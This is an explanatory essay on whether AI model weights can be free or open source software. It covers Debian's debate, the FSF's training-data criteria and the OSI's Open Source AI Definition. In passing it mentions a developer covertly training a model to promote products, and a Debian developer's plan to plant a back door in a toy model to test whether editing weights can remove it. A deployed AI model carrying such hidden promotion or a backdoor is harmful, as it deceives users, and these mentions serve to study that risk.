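Hartman compares models to the many programs that include a "minified" copy of someone else's JavaScript, which a tool has compressed until people can hardly read it. Maintainers rarely edit such a file and usually replace it with a newer version, much as AI developers replace base models. Debian has generally decided that the minified copy is not enough, because users should be able to make whatever changes they like. Hartman thinks models are different, since only well-funded organisations could use the missing material.

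That is a claim about cost, and the cost of training a given model falls over time. In the talk *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)*, Pappacoda (2025), another Debian developer, noted that a project called llm.c had trained the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in 20 minutes. Hartman is probably right about the largest models for now. But users can have a freedom that most of them can't afford to exercise, and free software has never required every user to be able to program.

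Mo Zhou, who has led Debian's work on this question, argued in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (October 2024) that without the training data, other people can build on a model but cannot inspect how it came about or improve the original. If an ordinary free program starts showing advertisements, any programmer can delete the lines responsible and recompile it, whereas if a model starts recommending products, only its developer can trace the cause and produce a clean version. This overstates the difficulty, because fine-tuning might well suppress the recommendations, just as four new messages corrected the ratio for "refund". But whoever did the fine-tuning could not be sure that the behaviour was gone from every topic.

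### Allbery's wider test

Russ Allbery, a Debian developer who used to maintain the project's copy of GNU Backgammon, has argued both sides of this question. The game uses a small neural network to play against the user, and Debian has distributed the network's weights since 2001. In *Concerns to software freedom when packaging deep-learning based appications* (2018), Allbery argued that these weights were the preferred form for changes. The developers had trained the network by making it play against itself and, as far as he knew, had kept no special dataset. To change the network, they would either train it further or start again, and any user could do the same.

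Allbery has since rejected this view, in a long message to *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a discussion of the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG). Weights allow some of the changes people want to make, but Allbery doubts that they allow all of them. More importantly, Allbery thinks source code should be auditable as well as the preferred form for changes. People or their tools should be able to see how the software was made. Weights don't allow this because they do not reveal, for example, how someone chose to label the data. This was a problem for the spam filter's user, who could change the numbers for "refund" but could not discover the two wrong labels.

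Allbery is especially concerned about deliberate tampering. A company could train a model to praise its own products, or those of firms that paid it. Finding this in the training data would be difficult, but people could build tools to search for it. Without the data, they would have to work backwards from the model's behaviour, which Allbery considers far harder. Free software has always allowed developers to put advertising in their programs, provided everyone else may remove it.

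The wider test has some basis in freedom 1, which covers studying a program as well as changing it. But it is stricter than Debian's past practice. Hartman points out that the DFSG do not mention transparency, and that Debian has usually assumed the form developers edit is transparent enough. Allbery describes the test as a personal definition of source code.

A download link is also not enough for an audit, because a developer might publish a dataset that differs from the one it used, by accident or on purpose. In an earlier message, Allbery observed that nobody can know whether they have the real source until they have used it to reproduce the model. For a large language model, that means paying for the whole training run again.

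### What researchers have learned from open data

Training data can also help people study a model without changing it. Ai2 publishes the training data and training code for its OLMo models, along with copies of the weights saved at many points during training. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used all three in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*. They resumed training partly trained versions of OLMo on the original text, but replaced some of it with passages about things that do not exist. Because the model could not have seen these "facts" anywhere else, the researchers could measure the probability it assigned to the correct completion of a sentence before each exposure, immediately afterwards, and as ordinary training continued.

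Each exposure raised the probability the model gave to the invented fact, but the model then gradually forgot much of what it had gained. It retained a fact when further exposures came before the earlier gains had worn off. The model forgot faster when a passage was repeated word for word than when it was paraphrased, and more slowly when it was trained in larger batches. This may explain why language models are often unreliable about obscure subjects. If a fact appears rarely in the training data, a model may forget it before the next exposure.

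Someone with only a model's final weights could fine-tune it on the same invented passages, but could not observe it losing the new facts over the rest of its original training. The study is therefore good evidence that open data extends the freedom to study. It is weaker evidence that data alone is a model's source, because the researchers also needed the training code and partly trained versions of the model, and most definitions of openness barely cover those versions.

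### When nobody can supply the data

Sometimes a developer has deleted the training data. In the same Debian discussion, Matthew Vernon (2025) asked what the preferred form is when the developers would start from scratch to retrain the model. They would not edit the old data, so it is hard to call it their preferred form. Allbery's 2018 position suggests that if the developers have nothing better than the weights, the weights are the source.

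This would let a developer turn a nonfree model into a free one by deleting its data, although its users would be no better off. Allbery now holds that providing source code should mean more than putting users on an equal footing with the developer, and that a model without its data remains nonfree even if nobody kept a copy. Under this view, nobody can ever make some models free, even if their developers are willing.

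Whether training data counts as part of a model's source code may depend on where the data came from. If a program generated it by playing games against itself, the program and its settings are arguably enough, because anyone can use them to generate more data of the same kind. Data that people collected or labelled by hand contains decisions that a fresh collection would not reproduce.

GNU Backgammon's training data still existed. Stefano Zacchiroli (2025), a computer scientist and Debian developer, asked on the game's mailing list and received links, some only in private messages, to a training program under the GPL and a set of training data with no licence. He could not run the program, which is written in Python 2, a version Debian no longer supplies. Hardly anyone could have found or used the source of this small, harmless model, even though it came from a free-software project.

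In other cases the data exists but the developer is not allowed to pass it on. Allbery considers a model that recognises cats in photographs. Training it is probably fair use of the photographs, whatever their licence. But without the photographers' consent, nobody can distribute the labelled photographs under free terms, so the model has no source and is not free software. It is lawful and perhaps useful, like many proprietary programs. The Free Software Foundation also regards models trained on medical records as nonfree, though it thinks using one may sometimes be excusable.

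The Debian developer Aigars Mahinovs proposed a way round this in the same discussion. If copyright in the training material does not survive the training process, he argued, Debian could treat that material as facts about the world, like the positions of the stars, which anyone can observe again with much the same results. Debian would then require free software for running and training the model, and either free software for gathering the data or at least instructions for gathering it by hand. It would not require the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's requirement of "data information" rests on a similar idea.

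Mahinovs supported the legal premise by pointing to the lack of large lawsuits from companies such as Disney. This was weak evidence even in April 2025, since the *New York Times* was already suing OpenAI over training. Even if the premise is correct, instructions for gathering similar data help people replace a model but do little to help them study the one they have. Someone who collected ten new e-mails could train a new and possibly better spam filter, but they still would not know that the old filter depended on two wrong labels.

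Another problem with requiring the data is that a model could suddenly stop being free, without any change to its weights, if its data became unavailable. Programs that depend on the model would stop being free too. Hartman notes that the makers of one unusually open model had to withdraw part of its dataset after release, apparently for copyright reasons. In such a case, users who had kept a copy of the data could still study the model, but might not be allowed to share that copy.

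### Debian's attempt to settle the question

Debian needs a practical answer to what counts as a model's source code because it must decide which packages go into "main", the part of its archive that makes up the free operating system. Every package in "main" must comply with the DFSG. A reply in *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* noted that the project relies on the working interpretation of the team that admits new packages. Free programs that depend on nonfree ones and programs that are themselves nonfree go into separate sections, called "contrib" and "non-free" respectively.

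In 2019, Zhou drafted a machine learning policy that divided models into free models, nonfree models, and an intermediate class that Zhou named ToxicCandy. According to the definition quoted in *Bits from /me* (2019), a ToxicCandy model has a free licence, but its training data is unknown or nonfree. Most open-weight models belong to this class. Debian never adopted the draft, and a message in *Team Page* (2025) still described it as "very unofficial" in March 2025, shortly before Zhou sought a formal decision.

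Zhou proposed a general resolution, a vote of all Debian developers. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records that the discussion period began on 21 April 2025 and that eight developers seconded the proposal. The proposal stated that a model released under a suitable licence, but without its original training data or training program, does not comply with the DFSG and cannot go into main. It did not decide whether such a model could go into non-free.

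In an appendix that Debian published with the proposal, Zhou predicted that almost no useful model could enter main and that people would call the project too conservative. Zhou also described what the appendix called a temporary paradox. In the early days of free software, one person could write a program such as Emacs and declare it free. Volunteers cannot easily train a large model, so they would be defining a kind of free AI that they could not yet make. On the other hand, users could download models from elsewhere, and Debian would not have to copy packages of 10 gigabytes or more to thousands of servers.

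Thorsten Glaser, another Debian developer, offered a stricter and more detailed text, *[RFCv2] Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*. A model could be in main only if every work used to train it was available, auditable and under a free licence, and all the training software was already in main. Debian would either train the model itself when building the package or be able to retrain it with effectively the same result, though individual weights could differ. Models in packages since before 2020 would have four extra years to comply.

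Glaser's text also treated the output of generative AI as derived from its training data, so code that a programmer wrote with the help of a nonfree model could not enter main. geofft (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, considered this the most drastic part of the text. Coding assistants were so popular that Debian probably already contained such code, and the rule would have committed the project to the strictest answer to an open legal question. geofft saw little difference between the two texts on models themselves. One developer had read even Zhou's as requiring the training data to be in main, although it did not state this.

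Hartman drafted an option that would have accepted weights as source in many cases, and Mahinovs drafted one based on treating data as facts. But much of the debate was about what would happen to software already in Debian. Mahinovs's message quotes another developer's list of programs at risk, which included Tesseract (which reads text in images), OpenCV (an image recognition library) and perhaps the speech program Festival. Some of these fears may have been exaggerated. In *Tesseract*, another LWN comment, pabs (2025) recalled that Tesseract had improved enough to meet even the stricter proposals.

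Allbery thought it would be simplest and most consistent to treat weights as the output of compilation and training data as the source, but listed several practical problems with this. The data is often huge, and hardly anyone wants to edit it. Allbery had often patched GNU Backgammon's ordinary code but had never considered changing its training data. Retraining may cost more than Debian wants to spend. Training involves some randomness, so a second run may not produce the same weights. Packagers would also have to press developers for data that the developers may not have kept.

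In *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), Zacchiroli questioned whether the rule would help users at all. If Debian removed the models, maintainers would alter programs to download them on first use. Users would end up with the same weights, from somewhere Debian had not checked, and people who only wanted to fine-tune a model would no longer find it in the archive. Allbery had already answered a similar point by saying that users can get nonfree data elsewhere and Debian need not host it. Zacchiroli's objection seems right as a prediction about convenience and security, but it does not bear on whether weights are source code. Someone who accepts it could still consider the models nonfree and conclude that Debian should distribute some of them.

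In the same discussion, Allbery agreed with another developer that models already in main seemed to break the existing rule on source code. Debian had accepted them because their licences looked acceptable and nobody had thought about the data. Any strict option would therefore change Debian's practice shortly before a new release, and nobody had a list of the affected packages or a plan for them. Similar licensing disputes had taken several votes between 2004 and 2008 to settle. Mahinovs saw no need to hurry and suggested working out the options in person at Debian's annual conference.

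Zhou withdrew the proposal in early May 2025, writing in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was "underprepared" to vote. Hartman formally withdrew the rival option on 8 May, acknowledging in *Withdrawing my option* (2025) that it had never attracted enough seconders. Zhou planned to scan the archive for files that might contain models, and also wanted to plant a back door in a toy model using only a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer. People who considered weights the preferred form for changes could then try to remove the back door by editing the numbers.

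Debian has not settled the question since. In November 2025, Pappacoda told a conference that language models were still too large for Debian to retrain. Even the original dataset for GPT-2 was 40 gigabytes, while the largest package in Debian was 1 gigabyte. But Pappacoda also said that not all AI models are language models, and that TinyStories, a dataset for training very small language models, is only about 2 gigabytes. In February 2026, Glaser asked to resubmit the counter-proposal (*GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*, 2026). Debian's vote that August was instead on whether contributors may use AI tools (*General Resolution*, 2026).

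The team that admits packages therefore still has to judge models case by case. Small, old models such as GNU Backgammon's entered main without anyone asking for their training data. In January 2025, a developer working on Debian's package of llama.cpp, a program that runs large language models, needed one for testing. The developer wrote in *Full open source datasets for testing and benchmarking?* (2025) that, as far as they knew, the archive had none. They added that even a model with free training data would pose a problem, because rebuilding a fairly trivial one would take dozens of hours on a graphics processor.

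## The Free Software Foundation's criteria for machine learning

The FSF maintains the free-software definition and, unlike Debian, does not have to rule on particular packages. Since 2024 it has been working out what the definition requires of machine learning. Its preliminary answer is that a machine learning application is free only if its training data is free too.

### From free licences to free training data

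In August 2023, during a discussion about the text editor GNU Emacs, someone asked whether the models behind chatbots are "just data" or more like object code, the machine instructions that a compiler produces. Stallman answered that the question was not crucial. He reasoned that a model certainly helps control the system's behaviour, and tentatively concluded that its developer ought to release it under a free licence. He knew of no model that met even this condition, because companies either kept their models on their own servers or released them under licences that restricted freedom 0.

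This argument works whether or not weights count as a program, but it supports only a condition on the licence. DeepSeek-V4 would satisfy that condition because it is under the MIT licence.

The FSF added training data to its criteria the following year. It set up a working group and published a preliminary statement on 22 October 2024. According to the FSF's monthly newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024), a free machine learning application needs free software, and its training data and related scripts must also respect the four freedoms of all users. The statement, as quoted by FOSS Force, applies this requirement to "all" of the training data. If the requirement is read literally, a single nonfree document among billions would make the whole application nonfree.

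The condition also requires more than publishing the data. A developer does not meet it by letting people search the data on a website or download it for research only.

Kooyman, the FSF's executive director, and Siewicz, its licensing manager, presented the work so far at FOSDEM in February 2025, in a talk titled *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*. They said that they were not experts in machine learning and wanted feedback, but their slides listed a few things as already known: users should get everything they need to control their computing, the training data should be free, and users should be able to retrain from scratch as well as train the existing model further.

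The slides also list other things that may matter for studying or changing an application, including the test data, the model's structure, the method of setting its initial weights, the learning rate, the batch size, and regularization, which discourages a model from memorising its examples. A developer can publish most of these in a few pages, and DeepSeek's technical report already gives many of them. The talk probably concentrated on training data because it is much harder to supply.

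### Why fine-tuning is not enough

The Free Software Foundation cited bias as the reason users need to be able to retrain a model from scratch. If a developer has trained a bias into a model, the speakers argued, further training can't remove it. Later in the same talk, however, they listed this claim among their open questions.

A weaker premise is enough to support the conclusion. As with the spam filter, fine-tuning may correct one fault and leave related ones that users can't find without the data. That is a reason to want both the data and the ability to retrain, although it might weaken as methods for examining models improve.

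The FSF also refuses to recognise degrees of freedom. It has always divided software into free and nonfree, and the speakers said they would do the same for machine learning systems. They feared that accepting "almost free" systems would gradually erode the possibility of fully free ones. They also hoped that a strict standard would encourage developers to look for ways to meet it. If some systems can never qualify, the FSF is content to call them nonfree.

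The same strictness prevents the FSF from adding other good causes to its definition. When an audience member asked about environmental damage, the speakers said they could almost guarantee that the criteria would not cover it. They could not call an application free if its use were limited in any way, even one they personally thought would benefit the world. This matches the FSF's rejection of the Llama and RAIL licences.

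Finally, the speakers wanted criteria for machine learning in general. They avoid the term "artificial intelligence" because they think these systems calculate without understanding anything. A language model can produce a recipe for artichokes without any idea of what an artichoke is. Many machine learning systems have datasets of a manageable size, but people tend to think free training data is unrealistic because they have in mind large language models, with their enormous collections of copyrighted and sometimes private text. The FSF hopes its standard will last another 40 years and does not want to lower it to accommodate how companies build one kind of system today.

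### No final criteria by December 2026

In February 2025 the speakers said they had no deadline, but that the work was "not going to take us years". Nearly two years later, the FSF does not appear to have published final criteria. The December issue of the Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2026) criticises Google for pressing schools to use machine learning, but lists no criteria among its contents.

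The FSF's demands have since become more specific. In April 2026, in the article on RAIL licences that Slashdot quoted, it listed what users need to control their computing: the complete training inputs, the training configuration settings, the trained model and the source code of the software. It had asked Anthropic for the same four things a month earlier. Any final criteria will probably include this list, though the FSF could still change how it treats data that nobody can release.

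### Nonfree but excusable

For most software, the FSF's moral judgement follows directly from its classification: a nonfree program is unjust, and people should avoid it. The October 2024 statement separates the two for some machine learning. In the passage that FOSS Force quotes, the FSF says that using a nonfree application could be ethically excusable under these conditions:

- The developer has a valid moral reason for withholding the training data, such as the privacy of medical records.
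- The application helps people do a specialised job that is vital for society, such as diagnosing disease or injury.
- All the software in the application is free.
- Users receive the application in a form that reasonably and flexibly supports further training, retraining differently from scratch, or both.

Suppose a group of hospitals trains a model to find fractures in X-rays. It publishes the weights and puts all the software under the GPL, but keeps the patients' X-rays private. Another hospital could fine-tune the model on its own patients' X-rays, or use the training code to make a new model from them. The original application would still be nonfree, but the second hospital might be justified in using it.

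The fourth condition is easier to meet than the FSF's test for freedom, because support for fine-tuning alone can be enough. The FSF therefore gives fine-tuning some moral weight, even though it doesn't think fine-tuning makes an application free. The exception probably would not cover DeepSeek-V4, because it is a general-purpose model, its release does not include the training code, and a contract with a data supplier is a weaker excuse than a patient's privacy.

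Soon after the statement appeared, a participant in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, argued from the OSI's side that the FSF was closer to the OSI than it seemed. The participant inferred that both organisations deny that training data is source code in the usual sense, and interpreted the medical exception as admitting that in some cases something can lack freedom and still be ethically acceptable. The participant also thought the FSF had not said unequivocally that developers must distribute training data with the four freedoms.

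The exception does depart from the FSF's usual equation of "nonfree" with "unethical", as the reply said, but it does not show any uncertainty about which applications are free. The FSF can excuse someone for using a nonfree medical model while maintaining that the model is nonfree. In the talk three months later, the speakers said they did not support the OSI's conclusion and were moving towards requiring the training data in full, which makes the reply's interpretation hard to sustain.

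They were less sure about the exception itself. In their slides, they listed as an open question whether it is morally justifiable to use an application whose training data is unavailable. One questioner raised the case of a system for detecting images of child sexual abuse, which must be trained on such images. Publishing them would further harm the victims. The speakers replied that a nonfree system might be justifiable there, but that they were still considering the question. They also suggested that a strict criterion might lead people to find solutions that protect privacy. That seems plausible for some medical data, since patients could consent to release it, but it is hard to see a solution for abuse images.

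The speakers also wondered whether some applications might be "free but trapped". The FSF used "trapped" for Java programs that were under free licences but needed nonfree software to run, because Java had no free implementation yet. An application whose software is free but whose data nobody may share could be in a similar position. The Java programs stopped being trapped once programmers had written a free implementation of the language. A free replacement for a dataset would lead to a different model, so the original would remain trapped.

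### The Anthropic settlement

In March 2026 the FSF applied its position to Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors had sued Anthropic in 2024 for downloading books from pirate archives to train its models. Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* explains that the court ruled the training fair use, which needs no permission, but did not decide whether the downloading was legal. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

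The FSF received notice of the settlement because the books included *Free as in Freedom*, Sam Williams's biography of Stallman, for which it holds a copyright. The book is under the GNU Free Documentation License, which allows people to use it for any purpose without payment, so the FSF had little reason to ask for money. According to extracts in Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, the FSF urged Anthropic and other developers that train on huge datasets from the internet to give every user the complete training inputs, the complete model, the configuration settings and the source code.

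The FSF's statement was less aggressive than Slashdot's headline suggests. The FSF said that if it took part in a lawsuit like this one and found that its copyright and licence had been violated, it would "certainly request user freedom as compensation". It also described itself as a small organisation that has to pick its battles.

The legal basis for such a request looks weak. Some Slashdot readers argued that a model trained on the book is a derivative work, so the book's copyleft documentation licence requires the model to be free. But if training is fair use, Anthropic did not need the licence to train on the book, and the copyleft condition would not bind it. Even the downloading may have been lawful in this case, since the licence lets anyone copy the book.

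To comply fully for its existing models, Anthropic would also have to release the complete training inputs, which include books whose authors have not allowed anyone to redistribute them. The company could share the FSF's book, but to give users a free model it would have to train a new one on text it is allowed to redistribute. The FSF's request is better read as a statement of what it thinks developers owe their users than as a remedy that a court might order.

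A judge later approved the settlement. Anthropic's deputy general counsel said more than 91% of eligible authors and publishers had claimed their payment, according to the Free Speech Center's *Judge approves $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books used to train chatbot*.

### Whether a useful model could qualify

A common objection to the FSF's position is that no useful model could satisfy it. The FSF could accept this and still defend its definition, since there was no complete free operating system when Stallman began the GNU Project either. But a standard that nothing useful could ever meet would be a poor guide for developers, so it matters whether the objection is true.

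Some developers already publish far more than DeepSeek does. Three families of models from 2025 show how far they have got:

| Model | What the developer publishes | Rights in the training data | Performance when released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion weights), from Ai2 | Weights from many stages of training, training code and data | Mostly web pages and documents whose authors keep their copyright | The larger reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size |
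| Apertus (8 and 70 billion), from Swiss public universities and their supercomputing centre | Weights from many stages, training code and scripts for rebuilding the dataset | Mostly public web pages, leaving out sites that have asked AI crawlers to stay away | About level with Llama 3.1, a year older, on general language tests, but weaker at mathematics and code |
| Comma (7 billion), from EleutherAI and its partners | Weights, training code and data | Public-domain and openly licensed text from the Common Pile, a collection of about 8 terabytes | Similar to Llama 2's 7-billion model of 2023, but well behind Qwen3's 8-billion model |

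Olmo and Apertus are probably nonfree by the FSF's standard, although people can study and retrain them much more easily than most open-weight models. Ai2 can put an open licence on Olmo's training data as a database, but it can't license web pages that other people wrote. Users can download the data and train on it, but they may lack permission to publish altered versions of some pages. Apertus's developers respected websites' opt-outs, but site owners who didn't opt out have not thereby granted anyone the four freedoms.

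Comma comes closest. The licences that the Common Pile accepts allow anyone to use, change and share the text for any purpose, so it excludes text whose licence forbids commercial use or modification. Some uncertainty remains, because a website may put an open licence on text it does not own, and because many open licences require users to credit the author. When someone at the FSF's talk asked how a model should handle attribution, the speakers had no clear answer.

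The objection is therefore too strong. A model such as Comma can classify documents, and developers can fine-tune it for narrow tasks. But no model trained only on free text has matched the best open-weight models of its size and date. Part of the difference comes from the amount of training, since Comma was trained on one or two trillion tokens, depending on the version, and Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. Comma's developers could not have closed the gap just by buying more computing power, because they were already repeating some sources several times. There is much less openly licensed text than text on the web as a whole.

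The gap therefore depends partly on copyright law. An audience member at the talk warned of attacks by copyright holders and regulators. The speakers answered that the FSF uses copyright to keep software free but does not want to support people who use it to block the flow of information. Yet under the FSF's criterion, a model trained on a web page can't be free if the page's author refuses to license it, even where the law allows the training. The OSI's approach avoids this result because it asks for a description of data that the developer can't share.

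Stallman has become slightly more optimistic. In August 2026, in Hall's *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman*, he said that since January he had heard of one large language model that "seems to be released with freedom", including its training inputs. He did not name the model, but said the FSF would describe it as free if this proved true.

### The cost of retraining

Another objection is that even if some models could qualify, few people would benefit. A right to retrain a model from scratch seems useless to anyone without many processors.

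A rough calculation shows the cost. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each weight that the model uses on each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so

operations = 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴

A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 6.7 million hours for this. At $2 an hour, the total is about $13.5 million. The same method gives roughly $1.6 million for the larger Olmo 3 model, which trained on about six trillion tokens, and $58,000 for the version of Comma that trained on one trillion.

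These figures cover a single successful run of the main training stage. They leave out staff, data preparation, failed attempts and later stages such as reinforcement learning. But someone who follows a published recipe can skip many of the experiments that its developer had to pay for.

Few individuals could afford any of these runs. The usual reply is that a freedom can benefit people who never exercise it. The free-software definition makes this point about freedom 3, which gives the whole community a chance to benefit from one person's changes. If a university retrained a model without some unreliable documents and published the new weights, a user could switch to the new version, provided it was small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

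This reply is convincing for a model like Comma, since many universities and companies could find $58,000, but it is less convincing for the largest models. A volunteer can fix a fault in an ordinary program in an evening, and the maintainers can combine that fix with hundreds of others with little work, whereas each new choice of training data requires another training run. Users could combine their changes into one run, but they would have to agree on them, and a small group with unusual needs might never persuade anyone to pay. The public funding of Apertus shows that institutions outside the large technology companies can train a model with 70 billion weights, but it doesn't show that they would do so whenever users wanted a change.

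Many people also lack the computing power to run large models themselves, so they use them through a company's website. Stallman told Hall that this "inherently subjugates" users, because they can't modify the copy on someone else's server, even if the program is free. Users could instead rent processors and run a copy they could change, but this takes more money and skill than using a website.

The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that a right to retrain would soon give most users practical control over the largest models. It does not show that releasing the training data is pointless. People can search a dataset without retraining anything, and researchers have studied OLMo by resuming its training from saved weights instead of paying for a full run. As training becomes cheaper, only people who have the data will be able to take advantage of the lower cost.

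## The Open Source AI Definition and the quarrel over training data

On 28 October 2024, the Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). The Free Software Foundation had issued a preliminary statement on the same question six days earlier and was still consulting. The OSAID lets a developer withhold some training data and still call a model open source, as long as the developer describes the data in detail. Most arguments about the OSAID concern this rule.

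### What the definition requires

The OSAID adopts the FSF's four freedoms with minor wording changes. People must be free to use an AI system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works and inspect its components, to modify it for any purpose (including to change its output), and to share it with or without modifications.

As in the free-software definition, the freedoms to study and modify require access to the preferred form for making changes. For a machine learning system, the OSAID divides this form into three parts:

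- Data information: a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". It must cover all the data, including any that the developer can't share, and explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list the data that is public or available from third parties, and where to get it.
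- Code: the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed the data and the settings the developer used.
- Parameters: the weights and any other configuration settings of the model.

The code must carry a licence that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) has approved, such as MIT or the GPL. The data information and parameters need only "OSI-approved terms". The OSI chose the broader word "terms" because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers weights, so a licence may not be the right legal tool for them. The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the terms must still guarantee all four freedoms, so a developer can't use them to forbid particular uses.

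The Open Source AI Definition's requirement for training code goes further than the OSI's definition for ordinary software, which does not require developers to supply a compiler. The OSI's reason is that compilers are standardised, so a programmer can use a different one. Training code is not standardised, and someone without the developer's version may be unable to repeat the training.

Developers who describe a release only as "open source weights" must still provide the same data information and code as they would for an "open source AI system".

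### Four classes of data

The OSI sorts training data by what the law lets a developer do with it. The FAQ sets out four classes, all of which a developer may use to train an open source model:

| Class | Meaning | What the developer must supply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, keep, change and reshare it | The data | Books in the public domain |
| Public | Anyone can inspect it while it remains available | Full details of where to obtain it | Web pages whose authors keep their copyright |
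| Obtainable | Anyone can get it, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to obtain it | A newspaper archive that a publisher sells |
| Unshareable | The developer can't share it, for reasons it can explain | A detailed description of what it is, how it was collected and its characteristics | Patients' medical records |

The OSAID's FAQ is stricter about open data than the definition itself. The definition requires developers to list publicly available training data and say where to find it, but not to supply any data. A developer who trained a model on public-domain books could therefore comply by linking to the library that hosts them, though the link would give others access to the books only while the library's website stayed online.

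The classes also depend on where people are, because the meaning of "public domain" and the rules on fair use and privacy differ between countries. An American company may be confident that it can use a collection freely, but not that it can promise the same to a university in Germany.

The class of unshareable data looks the easiest to abuse. The FAQ gives personal information as an example but does not list all the reasons that qualify, so a company that feared a lawsuit might claim that its data was unshareable. It would still have to reveal where the data came from, which is probably what such a company most wants to hide.

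### How the OSI wrote the definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began discussing open source AI in 2022 with podcasts and panels. In early 2023 it proposed a slow drafting process that would have ended in 2025, modelled on the one that produced version 3 of the GPL. According to a later OSI report, its partners unanimously thought this would take too long. Companies were already misusing the term "open source AI", and EU regulators might write their own definition. The OSI's board set a deadline of October 2024 and required that the definition include real examples of systems that qualify and have the support of people who develop, deploy, use and are affected by AI.

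Participants at three workshops, in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa, adapted the four freedoms to AI in late 2023. Deciding which parts of a system people need to exercise those freedoms was harder. In February 2024 the OSI formed four working groups, with 32 listed members in total, to examine Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and the image recognition library OpenCV. The Llama 2 group included two Meta employees, as well as Mo Zhou and Stefano Zacchiroli of Debian. Half of the Pythia group came from EleutherAI, which developed Pythia.

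The members voted on a list of components that the Linux Foundation had drawn up, and the OSI sorted the results into four grades. Training code, inference code, the architecture and the weights were "required". Data-preparation code was "likely required". Training datasets were "maybe required", the same grade as research papers and user documentation. Model cards were "likely not required".

The OSI then put everything graded "likely required" or higher into its next draft, version 0.0.6. It acknowledged that this cutoff was arbitrary and meant to test whether a definition that did not require the training data would still exclude Llama, Grok and Phi while including Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States.

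Starting in May 2024, volunteers tested the hypothesis by reviewing 13 systems that called themselves open. Most could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents. The FAQ nevertheless presents this phase as validating the working groups' view that data mattered less than code. That overstates what the reviews could show, because the volunteers checked which systems would pass a draft that already did not require the data. They did not compare what people can do to a model with and without its data.

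The process drew complaints from the start. People who could not travel said that the early workshops excluded them, and the OSI moved most of the work online. Forum members thought analysing Llama 2 was a waste of time, since it could never have qualified. In September 2024 a forum discussion revealed that the Llama 2 group had been able to vote −1 on a component while the other groups could not. The OSI removed those votes, recounted and got the same grades.

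Some critics thought the exclusion of data was deliberate. In *The Missing Third Leg*, Sam transcribed all 18 of the OSI's online town halls to document how training data had been left out "by [Co-]Design". Carlo Piana, then the OSI's chair, called the process "well-developed, thorough, inclusive and fair", as quoted in BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024). The OSI says more than 50 volunteers from nearly 30 countries took part, and estimates that 31% were developers of open source AI and 90% were end users.

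A more basic objection is that a vote was the wrong way to decide. A reply to the Open Source Initiative's *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* (2024) argued that it did not matter whether the OSI had used voting, consensus or a coin toss. The OSI accepted that data is essential for studying a system, and studying is one of the four freedoms, so the reply concluded that the definition had to require the data. The reply seems right about what a vote can establish. Practitioners can report which parts they usually work with, but if users need the data to study a model, a majority vote can't change that. The OSI has to argue that a good description of the data is enough for studying a model, or that some other consideration outweighs the loss.

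### Which models pass

The OSI published these results from the 2024 reviews:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Ai2), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would probably pass with a different licence | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
| Failed | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (X), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

These are not certifications, and some rest on thin evidence. LLM360 reviewed its own models, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) gave no result for three of the 13 systems. The OSI also changed its assessment of Falcon. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written while version 0.0.8 was under discussion, said that Falcon failed for lack of data information and would fail even under an open source licence. The later report counts Falcon among the models that need only a new licence to pass.

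The failures show why an ordinary open-weight release does not qualify. Phi-2 is under the MIT licence and Mixtral under Apache 2.0, so restrictions on use were not the reason they failed. DeepSeek-V4 would fail in the same way, because of its missing code and vague account of the data. Even if the company published all its code, it would still have to disclose its data sources to qualify, including data obtained under contract.

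Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases had the account of their training data that the OSAID requires, which suggests that the definition is demanding in practice. Nearly all of the big AI companies' models fail it, which counts against the view that it is a concession to those companies.

### The OSI's case against requiring all the data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) argues that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. A company that keeps its data secret can train on any data it can legally use. Under a strict rule, an open source developer could train only on data it may also legally redistribute, which is a much smaller amount. EU copyright law, for instance, permits text and data mining, but the OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) notes that this exception does not extend to sharing the texts afterwards. The OSI wants open and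 proprietary developers to be able to train on the same kinds of data.

Privacy is a separate reason not to require the release of all training data. Patients may agree to let researchers train a diagnostic model on their records without agreeing to publication. Communities may have rules about who can share Indigenous knowledge, and these rules don't fit copyright licences. The OSI does not want a data requirement to make open source AI impossible in such fields.

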